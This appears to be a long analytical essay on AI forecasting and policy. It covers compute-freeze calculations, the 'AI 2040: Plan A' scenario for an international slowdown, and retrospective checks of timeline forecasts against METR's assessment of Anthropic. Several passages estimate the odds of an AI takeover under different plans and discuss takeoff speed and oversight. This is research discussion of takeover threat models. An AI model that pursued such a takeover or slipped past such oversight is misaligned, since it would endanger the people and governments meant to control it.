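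However, among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5x a year. If this continues to 2028, the median innovation will still use a tenth to a hundredth as much computation as the largest training runs of 2025. At the same pace, it would match those runs between 2030 and 2033, and a computation budget fixed at their size would then cover very few such projects. Researchers may have used more only because they had more, and Barnett expects them to economise if chips become scarce. His figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Including these would make past research look more dependent on computing power.

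DeepSeek comes closest to a natural experiment, because export controls limited its access to the best chips. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Scarcity did not prevent good algorithms. But the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, so some of their value depended on having large training runs. DeepSeek could also build on methods that better-equipped companies had published, whereas a worldwide freeze would leave no better-equipped companies to learn from.

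#### Evidence from inside the companies

The newest figures come from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post by IT之家, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

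These figures are strong evidence that capability can rise quickly without much larger pretraining runs, but weaker evidence about a freeze, because reinforcement learning and the experiments that show which training methods work also use computing power. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

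METR's investigation of Anthropic in November 2026 bears on β more directly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises it as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This favours the lower half of METR's range for β, where the freeze is less secure. But Anthropic's computing power grew throughout the period, which can hide diminishing returns. Outsiders also can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who feared that the details would give others a roadmap for going faster.

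Under a freeze, software would probably keep improving, but at well below 5x a year. The rate could stay at 5x only if experiments hardly mattered, yet companies spend heavily on them. How fast progress would slow is much less certain, because all of this evidence comes from years when computing power was growing.

A company could test the effect of a freeze by giving one research team a fixed number of chips and people for a year. In METR's equation, before any help from automation, the pace of the team's improvements would fall from 5x a year to about 2.2x if β is 0.65, and to about 3x if β is 0.3. If the pace stayed near 5x, computing power would matter less than METR assumes. The team would have to work without discoveries from the rest of the company, or the test would understate the effect of a freeze.

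### From a solution to a rule

The solved limits concern growth, and a one-time cut in computing power achieves much less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than expected. In METR's model, losing 90% of all chips removes 2.3 units of effective compute, less than a year of growth at the trend. Research would also slow, but if computing power then resumed growing 2.6x a year, the goal would still not be met at the central values.

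Growth is currently well above the limits. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. With a β of 0.65, METR's equation limits growth in total computing power to between 1.1x and 1.9x a year, depending on 1/v. Even if sales stayed level, the total would grow, because companies would be adding new chips to those they already have.

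A rule also has to limit a quantity that matters for the result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the data OpenAI published but sees drawbacks in using pretraining loss as the measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it would reach a limit on loss first, although it scores 137 on the capability index and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

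In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead restrict the computing power that companies use to improve AI capabilities. They prefer a definition of this work that leaves room for safety research and serving customers over the simplest one, which would count everything an AI company does. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

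They also treat activities that need little computation as negligible. This may be a problem, since nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took a negligible number of operations to test. Several of these were ways to spread training over many chips, so testing them took little time but a lot of hardware. A limit on total operations would barely affect such work, but a limit on the number of chips a team can use at once would.

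## AI 2040: Plan A as a test of backward planning

The compute-freeze calculation gives the growth in computing power that would still allow a delay until 2040. It doesn't cover who would accept such a limit or how everyone else would react. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to answer those questions with *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a detailed story in which the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived around 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the scenario's six authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

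### The plan and its alternatives

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) recounts the story year by year. AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American election. In 2029 the president proposes an agreement to end the race, and China accepts. Companies declare their large holdings of chips, and all new training runs stop while existing models keep running. By the end of the year most of the world has joined.

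Research resumes in 2030 under new rules. Nearly all of it is public, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Regulators slow progress whenever they need more time to be confident of safety, and they favour bigger training runs over better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. As a deterrent, each side builds its new data centres where the other could destroy them. AI matches the top human experts in every field in 2035 and stays at that level until a careful move towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

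AI 2040: Plan A compares this with other courses the United States could take. Eli Lifland, one of its six authors, made the estimates in the middle columns below, assuming that an attempt at each plan begins in early 2029. Takeoff here means the time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over the world. The last column gives the range of five authors' odds that the plan is the one that happens.

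| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
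| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development, has no row because Lifland's comparison gives no estimates for it. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but they still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown agreement to collapse within about a decade, after which the race would restart with less safety research done.

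Lifland says he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D, but not in the exact figures. The individual authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. These estimates partly support Lifland's conclusion, because every author ranks A above D, but the advantage is at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt.

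The comparison with Plan C is less secure. Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover in the Plan C story at about 20%, which is at the low end of the group's range for Plan A. The two figures may be based on different implementations, but if they are comparable, Greenblatt's case for Plan A has to rest on other benefits, such as a lower risk of war or of a few people gaining control. In an earlier set of lettered plans, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a risk of only 7% for a ten-year slowdown with strong international cooperation, so estimates for this kind of plan vary a good deal even among people who favour it.

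### What the authors recommend and what they predict

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction", but that applies only to the adoption of the plan. The objection that the two governments will never sign therefore doesn't contradict their claims. They do predict what would follow if the plan were adopted, including economic growth of 50% in 2032.

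In a model, the analyst would set the plan as an input, and its effects would be the output. This division is harder to maintain in a story, because the United States has to keep making choices after 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that by convention America makes only good decisions, while everyone else follows their own incentives and tries to thwart America when that benefits them.

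American policy is thus like the deposit, which the saver controls, and China's behaviour is like the interest rate, which she doesn't. This is a reasonable way to write advice for one government. But the saver decides for herself every year, whereas the president who signs in 2029 can't decide for whoever wins the elections of 2032 and 2036. The story's account of American politics in the 2030s is therefore a hope as well as a forecast. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* expresses regret that the two weren't separated better, and gives this as part of the reason for writing a supplement on the plan's assumptions.

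### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040* has a chosen end and dated steps, like a backcast, but it tells the story forward from 2027 and includes no chain of necessary conditions leading back from 2040. It is closest to the forward check that completes a backcast, carried out at great length.

Writing the scenario did involve some backward reasoning. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from an early draft. The authors wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. When they asked what the pause required, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added earlier in the story a crash programme to develop it, and their own policy priorities changed as a result.

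The group calls this test *scenario scrutiny*. A policy passes only if somebody can write a detailed and plausible history in which it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could do better by acting differently. For example, a policy might retrain workers who lose office jobs to AI so that they can do manual work. If AI researchers soon solve robotics, the workers lose those jobs too, and retraining has only postponed the problem.

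The saver's plan shows how scenario scrutiny differs from solving equations. The equation gives the smallest deposit that reaches 20,000 euros at each interest rate. For scenario scrutiny, she would write out the three years month by month. She might then notice that her lease ends in the second year, that her landlord will probably raise the rent, and that she can't make that year's deposit. Her model's equations don't account for a rent increase. But her month-by-month account covers only one interest rate and one set of deposits, so it can't show how close the plan is to failing.

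The two methods also support different conclusions. An empty region in a model rules out every combination within the stated ranges and equations. A convincing story shows only that one route seems possible, and failing to write one may just mean the writer lacked imagination. AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a building contractor, which helps weed out bad bids but doesn't settle who should get the job. It also warns that a story doesn't show which details matter, and that people overestimate the likelihood of events they have imagined vividly.

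Séb Krier, a critic who once worked for the UK government, argues that it is easy to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The authors reply that doing so coherently is very hard, because ideas they liked often turned out to contradict other parts of the plan. Both could be right, since consistency rules out many scenarios but the people who judged the consistency of this one were mostly its authors. Their tabletop exercises, in which different people play each government and company, are a somewhat more independent check. Having opponents of the plan write their own histories of it would be a better check still. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, asks for competing scenarios, including an indefinite halt and an international limit on chips.

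### How much less computing power slows a takeoff

Several supplements give quantitative estimates for the scenario. The most important one for the delay comes from the work on takeoff, where the authors' best guess is that a tenfold cut in the computing power used for AI research makes the takeoff 6 times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Larsen calls this number central to any estimate of what limits on computing power can achieve. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

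METR's small model gives a rough check. Its exponent on computing power is 0.69, so a tenfold cut in computing power slows software progress by a factor of 10^0.69, or 4.9, if the supply of labour stays the same. If AI does the research, fewer chips also mean less labour, and adding labour's exponent of 0.21 gives 10^0.9, or 7.9. The figure of 6 in AI 2040: Plan A lies between the two.

If the same proportional effect holds for larger and smaller cuts, a reader can solve for several quantities the plan depends on. The table starts from a one-year takeoff, the length Lifland expects under Plan D.

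| Slowdown from 10x less computing power | 3.5x | 6x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff with 5x less | 2.4 years | 3.5 years | 4.3 years |
| Length of takeoff with 30x less | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| Cut needed for a takeoff of ten years | 69x | 19x | 13x |
| Length of takeoff with 100x more | 30 days | 10 days | 6 days |

The first row fits a proposal that Kokotajlo made to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. He cited estimates that the leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research, and suggested reducing this to about 10%. By this rule, that fivefold cut would give between one and a half and three and a half years, which is useful but well short of a decade. A ten-year takeoff through limits on computing power alone would require a cut by a factor of 13 to 69. This range is so wide that a treaty with a fixed limit could easily be too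 loose.

The row for 30x less covers projects outside the agreement. Hamamoto reports that about 1% of existing computing power is initially unaccounted for in the scenario, and that Alexander's figure is 1.5%. The rules for declaring chips imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), so roughly 3 to 4 million are unaccounted for. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that an undeclared project would have at least 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the agreement. At the central figure, such a project would need about 14 years, which is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's report that the group calculates a safe delay of more than a decade. At the low end of the interval, it would need only six years, and the safe delay would end in about 2036.

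Open research could shorten all of these times, because an undeclared project could use every published improvement without having to discover it. Using a fuller model, "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates about a 10% chance that such a project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040. It considers the collapse of the agreement a much bigger danger, with about a 50% chance that the agreement dissolves or seriously degrades by then.

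If the risk is the same every year from 2030, that 50% implies about a 7% chance that the agreement fails each year. A five-year delay would then have a 71% chance of surviving, and a twenty-year delay a 25% chance. Extra time for safety research therefore comes with a greater risk that the agreement fails, and whether ten years is better than five depends on how much safer each additional year makes the eventual superintelligence. A useful sensitivity analysis would vary the yearly failure rate and the yearly safety gain together.

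### The economic model and what stays fixed

The economics supplements derive growth, employment and government revenue from the limits on AI and robots. The economy grows by about 50% in 2032, when AIs and robots do about 20% of all labour by value. They do about 85% in 2035. The share of people with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Below the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a reader quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

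For comparison, growth reaches about 15% in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI does 30% of labour's tasks. The two measures of AI's share differ, but automating office work can't account for growth of 50%. Most of that growth probably comes from robots and factories that produce more robots and factories. Krier objects to this step in particular, saying the model moves too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace almost all labour.

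In AI 2040, fees for computing and robot permits pay for a dividend to every American adult. In the version that Hamamoto read in October, the dividend starts at 45,000 dollars in 2032 and reaches about a million in 2035. Paying that to roughly 270 million adults would cost about nine times the US output of 2025. In July, Astral Codex Ten had given figures of 25,000 dollars in 2033 and 1.6 million in 2035. The dividend grew eightfold a year in the July figures and less than threefold a year in the October version, but the recommended policy was the same. AI 2040 says that these numbers are uncertain and that its only confident claim is that AI will transform the economy.

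The authors vary the policy when they compare plans, and their separate estimates show how much the results depend on who is judging. The story itself holds several important assumptions fixed, including that AI would fully automate its own research in 2030 without the agreement. Hamamoto explains that when the project began, Larsen saw roughly even odds of this happening by 2030. In September, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. On that estimate, an agreement in 2029 would come too late about half the time.

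AI progress could also be slower than Plan A assumes, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan would change in that case. Alexander had already conceded that if AI is on track to produce only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. A pause would then delay useful products while preventing little harm. Larsen would welcome scenarios that vary any of the plan's listed assumptions, and both of these timing cases would be good ones to start with.

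### Constraints that the exercise exposed

Counting chips doesn't stop algorithms from spreading, and one reader raised this problem in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement. The reader argued that unrestricted researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing AI research, as governments have imposed for radar and nuclear weapons. Others replied that the plan does include serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that perhaps 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of computing power.

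One author was open to tighter restrictions but pointed out that they would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant asked what would happen if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method. Each could use it in secret, so the agreement would hold only if both feared the result enough not to. Secrecy would therefore slow the spread of algorithms but remove one of the plan's main safeguards. If a very efficient method exists and researchers can find it without large experiments, neither version of the plan gives much protection.

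The second constraint concerns growth. The plan limits how capable each AI may become, but billions of AIs at the level of top experts can still transform an economy. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the United States grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. The American economy then grows by a quarter relative to China's every year, so after ten years the ratio between them has risen more than ninefold and the United States could easily overpower China. Limiting capability alone would have prevented an arms race in AI capability but still allowed one in economic growth. The plan therefore also had to limit robots and confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

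A third constraint comes from letting computing power keep growing. The world total reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, more than 200 times the amount implied for the start of the agreement. Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, calls this "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, companies could turn all those chips to AI research at once. By the rule in the table, a hundredfold increase in computing power would shorten a one-year takeoff to between 6 and 30 days. That estimate is probably too fast, since some experiments take a week however many chips are available. But even a takeoff of a few months would leave governments less time than they would have had without the agreement.

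Larsen accepts that a version of the plan could limit computing power instead of algorithms, and thinks this would be easier to enforce. The freeze calculation gives this version some support, since in METR's central case a freeze holds well past 2040. But progress through better algorithms could lead to compact systems whose reasoning people can't read, while bigger training runs would let companies keep designs they understand better. Davidson leans towards limiting computing power first but is unsure which version is safer.

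### The debate over Plan A

Many readers think the scenario needs too many unlikely things to go right. The authors largely agree, since they give the plan a chance of 3% to 15%. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi replies that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even more unlikely. That is true of any detailed scenario, but it doesn't show that this plan is sound. It matters more whether each unlikely step is essential. The plan requires China to take part, but it could probably survive without data centres in particular countries or a dividend of a particular size.

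Low odds alone are also no reason to give up on a plan. On Lifland's estimates, shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of a great future by about three points. His table doesn't show whether anyone can shift the odds that far.

The economist Pethokoukis (2026) objects more harshly in *Superintelligence soon*, proposing that one absurd premise should discredit a whole scenario, just as a jury may disregard all the testimony of a witness who has lied once. According to Hamamoto, Pethokoukis considers 50% growth in a single year close to science fantasy and points out that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. Most of the economists' arguments against explosive growth apply here too.

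But the principle fits witnesses better than scenarios. A witness who lies once may be lying throughout, whereas a wrong premise affects only the conclusions that depend on it. The million-dollar dividend and much of the wealth the plan offers to countries that join depend entirely on rapid growth. The case for slowing AI research depends on how quickly AI becomes dangerous, and AI could become dangerous while the economy grows at 5% a year if companies and regulators are slow to adopt it. A version of AI 2040: Plan A with ordinary growth would have made it easier to see which conclusions depend on rapid growth.

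Semafor finds the politics hard to believe, and compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside greed and personal interest for the sake of humanity. Alexander's account of China's motives answers part of this objection. In that account, China would be acting out of self-interest, because it shares the fear of losing control and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

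The story is weaker on the United States, which gives up a lead and then keeps to the agreement for a decade because the authors decided it would. Csaba Tóth, who commented on the announcement, points to a missing branch in which voters dislike AI companies, candidates compete to propose dramatic measures, and the government might take the companies over. He doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave such AI in private hands. The equilibrium test should have revealed this possibility, but the authors apply it mainly to other countries.

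*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the agreement gives the two sides no procedure for settling a dispute before one destroys the other's data centres, which could lead to regular crises like the Cuban missile crisis. Plan A's authors reply that they debated how much structure to prescribe and would gladly adopt a better design. Scenario scrutiny could also have caught this gap if it had covered the day after an ambiguous violation.

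Some readers also worry that the United States will have lost most of its lead by the end of the pause. Before the agreement, the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. By 2040, the plan divides the world's total so that the United States has 1.75 times as much as China. American companies will also have published their algorithms. If the agreement fails at that point, China will enter the new race in a far stronger position than it holds today. Davidson considers this a serious drawback but thinks the lower risk of an AI takeover outweighs it.

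Plan A can't remove that disadvantage without weakening the agreement, because the prospect of catching up is one of China's main reasons to sign. Preserving more of the American lead would make the United States safer after a collapse but give China less reason to join or stay. The best division of computing power therefore depends on how likely the agreement is to last. AI 2040: Plan A puts that chance at about 50%, so the terms for a collapse deserve as much attention as the terms for success.

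## Checking the analysis against what happened next

By late 2026, some scenario models were old enough to check against events. An analyst can check whether the actual value of an output fell within the range she gave for it, and whether the parameters she ranked as most influential were the ones that later changed the forecast. She can also sort revisions by whether they came from new data, a new judgement about a parameter, or new equations.

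A forecast with a wide range is hard to prove wrong. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave 10th and 90th percentile dates for the Automated Coder. Lifland's range runs from June 2027 to October 2070, so almost any outcome would fall within it. Kokotajlo's range, from January 2027 to April 2030, could miss much sooner. Even then, one miss would prove little, because an 80% range should miss one time in five. Checking many intermediate outputs, such as uplift or revenue, is a better test because they can be observed years before the milestone.

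### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The AI Futures Project has published enough dated forecasts to make this possible. The table gives each author's own median where there is one.

| Date | Milestone | Medians | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo about 2027, Lifland 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 | New equations |
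| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as anchors |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All authors 2027 | METR's estimate of current acceleration |

The rows are not fully comparable. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone than either. The August dates are also conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible.

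In December 2025 the model's median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the five-year shift, which is based on Lifland's settings. Two changes to the equations added three years. Giving AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated added two, partly because of a bug in the old model, and including the computing power that experiments need added one. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another year, and changes to other parameters added the last. New data showing that 80% time horizons were growing more slowly than expected accounted for only 0.6 of the five years.

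No sensitivity analysis of the old model's parameters could have revealed most of this shift. The new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. The authors' forecasts moved less than the model's. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo described his shift as more like 2027 to 2029.

The April 2026 revision came mostly from data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), after METR updated its measurements and tested newer models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

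A rough calculation separates the two effects. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 cuts the wait from January 2026 by 27%, which moves the date from late 2029 to late 2028. Requiring one year instead of three removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months, which gives the mid-2028 date he published. About two thirds of his shift therefore comes from measurements and a third from an impression of one model.

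In December, Kokotajlo had also written down what would change his mind. He would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends kept their pace or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026. He would lengthen them if revenue only doubled. He thought benchmark progress was more likely than not to slow within a year or two. By April, the fast benchmark trend had continued and Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year, so he shortened his timelines.

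### Replacing a parameter nobody could measure

The parameter with the largest known effect on the AI Futures Model determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Nobody had data that could settle its value, so it never caused a revision by itself, but disagreement about it was one of the reasons the forecasters gave in August for adding uplift and revenue as anchors. A high rank in a sensitivity analysis can thus show where a model needs a different equation.

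The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, the date is less than four months later. For the time horizon method, Kokotajlo had wondered whether a horizon of one month was enough for an Automated Coder or whether it would need one of 100 years. At a steady doubling time of 4 months, that difference moves the date by almost three and a half years.

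But current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, and using that as the starting value moves the date to spring 2030. The doubling-time estimate relies on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR (2026) had found in May that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

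All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for more confidence. That agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the parameters for each anchor. The group concedes that it may have favoured values that confirmed its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

### The November surprise

METR's November report on Anthropic estimated that overall progress was about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this to a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

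If METR's central estimate is right, the model failed this range check badly, and others' forecasts were wrong too. thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7x speed-up, and got a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a 1.2x speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods differ in structure, but several use Anthropic's own reports or METR's estimate, so they could all be wrong together. Filtering is also weaker when so few runs pass, because if the equations are wrong, the remaining runs may match the present for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model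 had failed.

The largest revisions in both directions concerned how much AI speeds up research before it takes over the work completely. The forecasters lowered their estimate of this speedup in December 2025 and raised it in November 2026. In April the group judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, but a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the speedup was at only 17% of its predicted level. Benchmark scores and data centres had raised the overall average, which partly hid this shortfall. By November the group put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change within months suggests that at least one of these estimates of the speedup was poor.

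The last three revisions all moved the dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that many people were belatedly making updates they should have made before. A forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should make it now. But if each direction is equally likely, three revisions in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias. thezvi also puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the group does.

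Other evidence points to slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Both findings could be true, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks while Naam's data cover messier work. A company could improve quickly on well-specified tasks without matching that progress on messier ones, but a forecast of full research automation depends on progress in both.

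### How much of METR's evidence is public

METR's main conclusions, benchmark result and account of the staff polls are public, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR accepts that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

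The public part leaves a wide range, and METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3x or 3x. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the benchmark estimate runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, an overall figure of 1.3x implies about 1.2x from AI, 1.4x implies 1.3x, and 3x implies 2.4x.

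The 80% is a guess that outsiders can't reproduce. Staff polls don't help much. Anthropic's employees reported being up to 12 times as productive with the newest model, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. The forecasters' November dates therefore depend heavily on trust in METR. That trust may be reasonable, since METR took no payment and saw far more than it could publish, but the input is still an expert's judgement and should be given a range.

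### An older model with new inputs

AI Futures Project reports that the Full Takeoff Model predicted human-level AI in 2040 with Davidson's settings, and that updating the figures for computing power and algorithms brings the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. (The median of Davidson's simulations was 2043.) The new inputs moved the date roughly a decade earlier without any change to the equations.

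Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a comparison by John Crox to trace most of the error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the real figure was nearer 200%. The post finds that they also left out longer training runs but were close on spending and the price of computing power.

In the Epoch AI figures that Crox used, physical computing power for training grew 3.6x a year. Effective compute therefore grows about 11x a year if the multiplier for algorithmic progress is 3.0, and 4.7x if it is 1.3. A gap that takes ten years to close at the higher rate takes about 15 at the lower one.

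Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had researched least. Her main source covered six image-recognition systems, for which the computation needed had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the benchmark in her source was easy. A thinly researched parameter should get a wide range, which would have ranked algorithmic progress higher in the sensitivity analysis and made it an obvious target for more work.

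Davidson's ranking of parameters measured their effect on the length of the takeoff, not on the date of human-level AI, so it could not have provided that warning.

### Running a model on the past

A backtest runs a model from an earlier date, using only what people knew then, and compares its output with what happened. Weather forecasters can do this thousands of times. Epoch AI did something similar when it examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It fitted each candidate curve to part of the data and scored it on the rest, which guards against curves that fit the past only because they are flexible.

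Kwa thinks a backtest is hardly feasible for automation before 2025, because AI was doing so little research that almost any model would have matched the data, and because the few measurements are hard to use. For example, METR's study from early 2025 found an uplift below 1, which METR's small model cannot produce.

Kwa later argued that estimates for 2025 and 2026 were already enough to exclude some slow settings. The hand version of METR's model shows how. Suppose automation stood at 37.5% in January 2026, and effective compute had grown 13x during 2025. Running the model back one year gives these starting points:

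| 1/v | Automation in January 2025 | Uplift in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.11 |
| 2.85 | 20% | 1.24 |
| 4.2 | 25% | 1.33 |

If automation is slow, AI must already have been helping a good deal at the start of 2025. Kwa assumed that automation was at most 20% then, which requires 1/v to be about 2.9 or less. This limit excludes every setting in the earlier grid that put 99% automation after 2036. Kwa made the argument about the AI Futures Model and thought it counted against the settings that delay the Automated Coder until 2049.

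The test's reliability depends on the two estimates of uplift. The 37.5% corresponds to an uplift of 1.6, a guess by the AI Futures Model's developers that Kwa took from the model's website. One of the developers replied that the uplift should have been 1.8, which would lower the limit on 1/v to 2.2. If automation was only 25% in January 2026, the bottom of METR's range, the limit rises to 8.9 and the test excludes nothing. The developer also doubted that anyone knew enough about uplift, or about its relation to automation, to narrow the forecasts much. Kwa remained unsure whether later tasks will be as easy to automate as the early ones, which no backtest can answer.

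METR's November estimate also tests its February model. In the model's first equation, automation multiplies the pace of software progress by (1 / (1 − f))^α. With α at 0.21, a speed-up of 1.7x requires AI to do at least 92% of research tasks, and with α at the top of METR's range, at least 78%. Yet Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, according to Infobae. Either the estimate of 1.7x is too high, or labour matters more than METR assumed, or AI helps in ways the equation doesn't include, such as choosing better experiments. The bottom of METR's range for the speed-up is easier to reconcile with the model, since it requires AI to do at least 63% of tasks.

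### Adjusting the output by judgement

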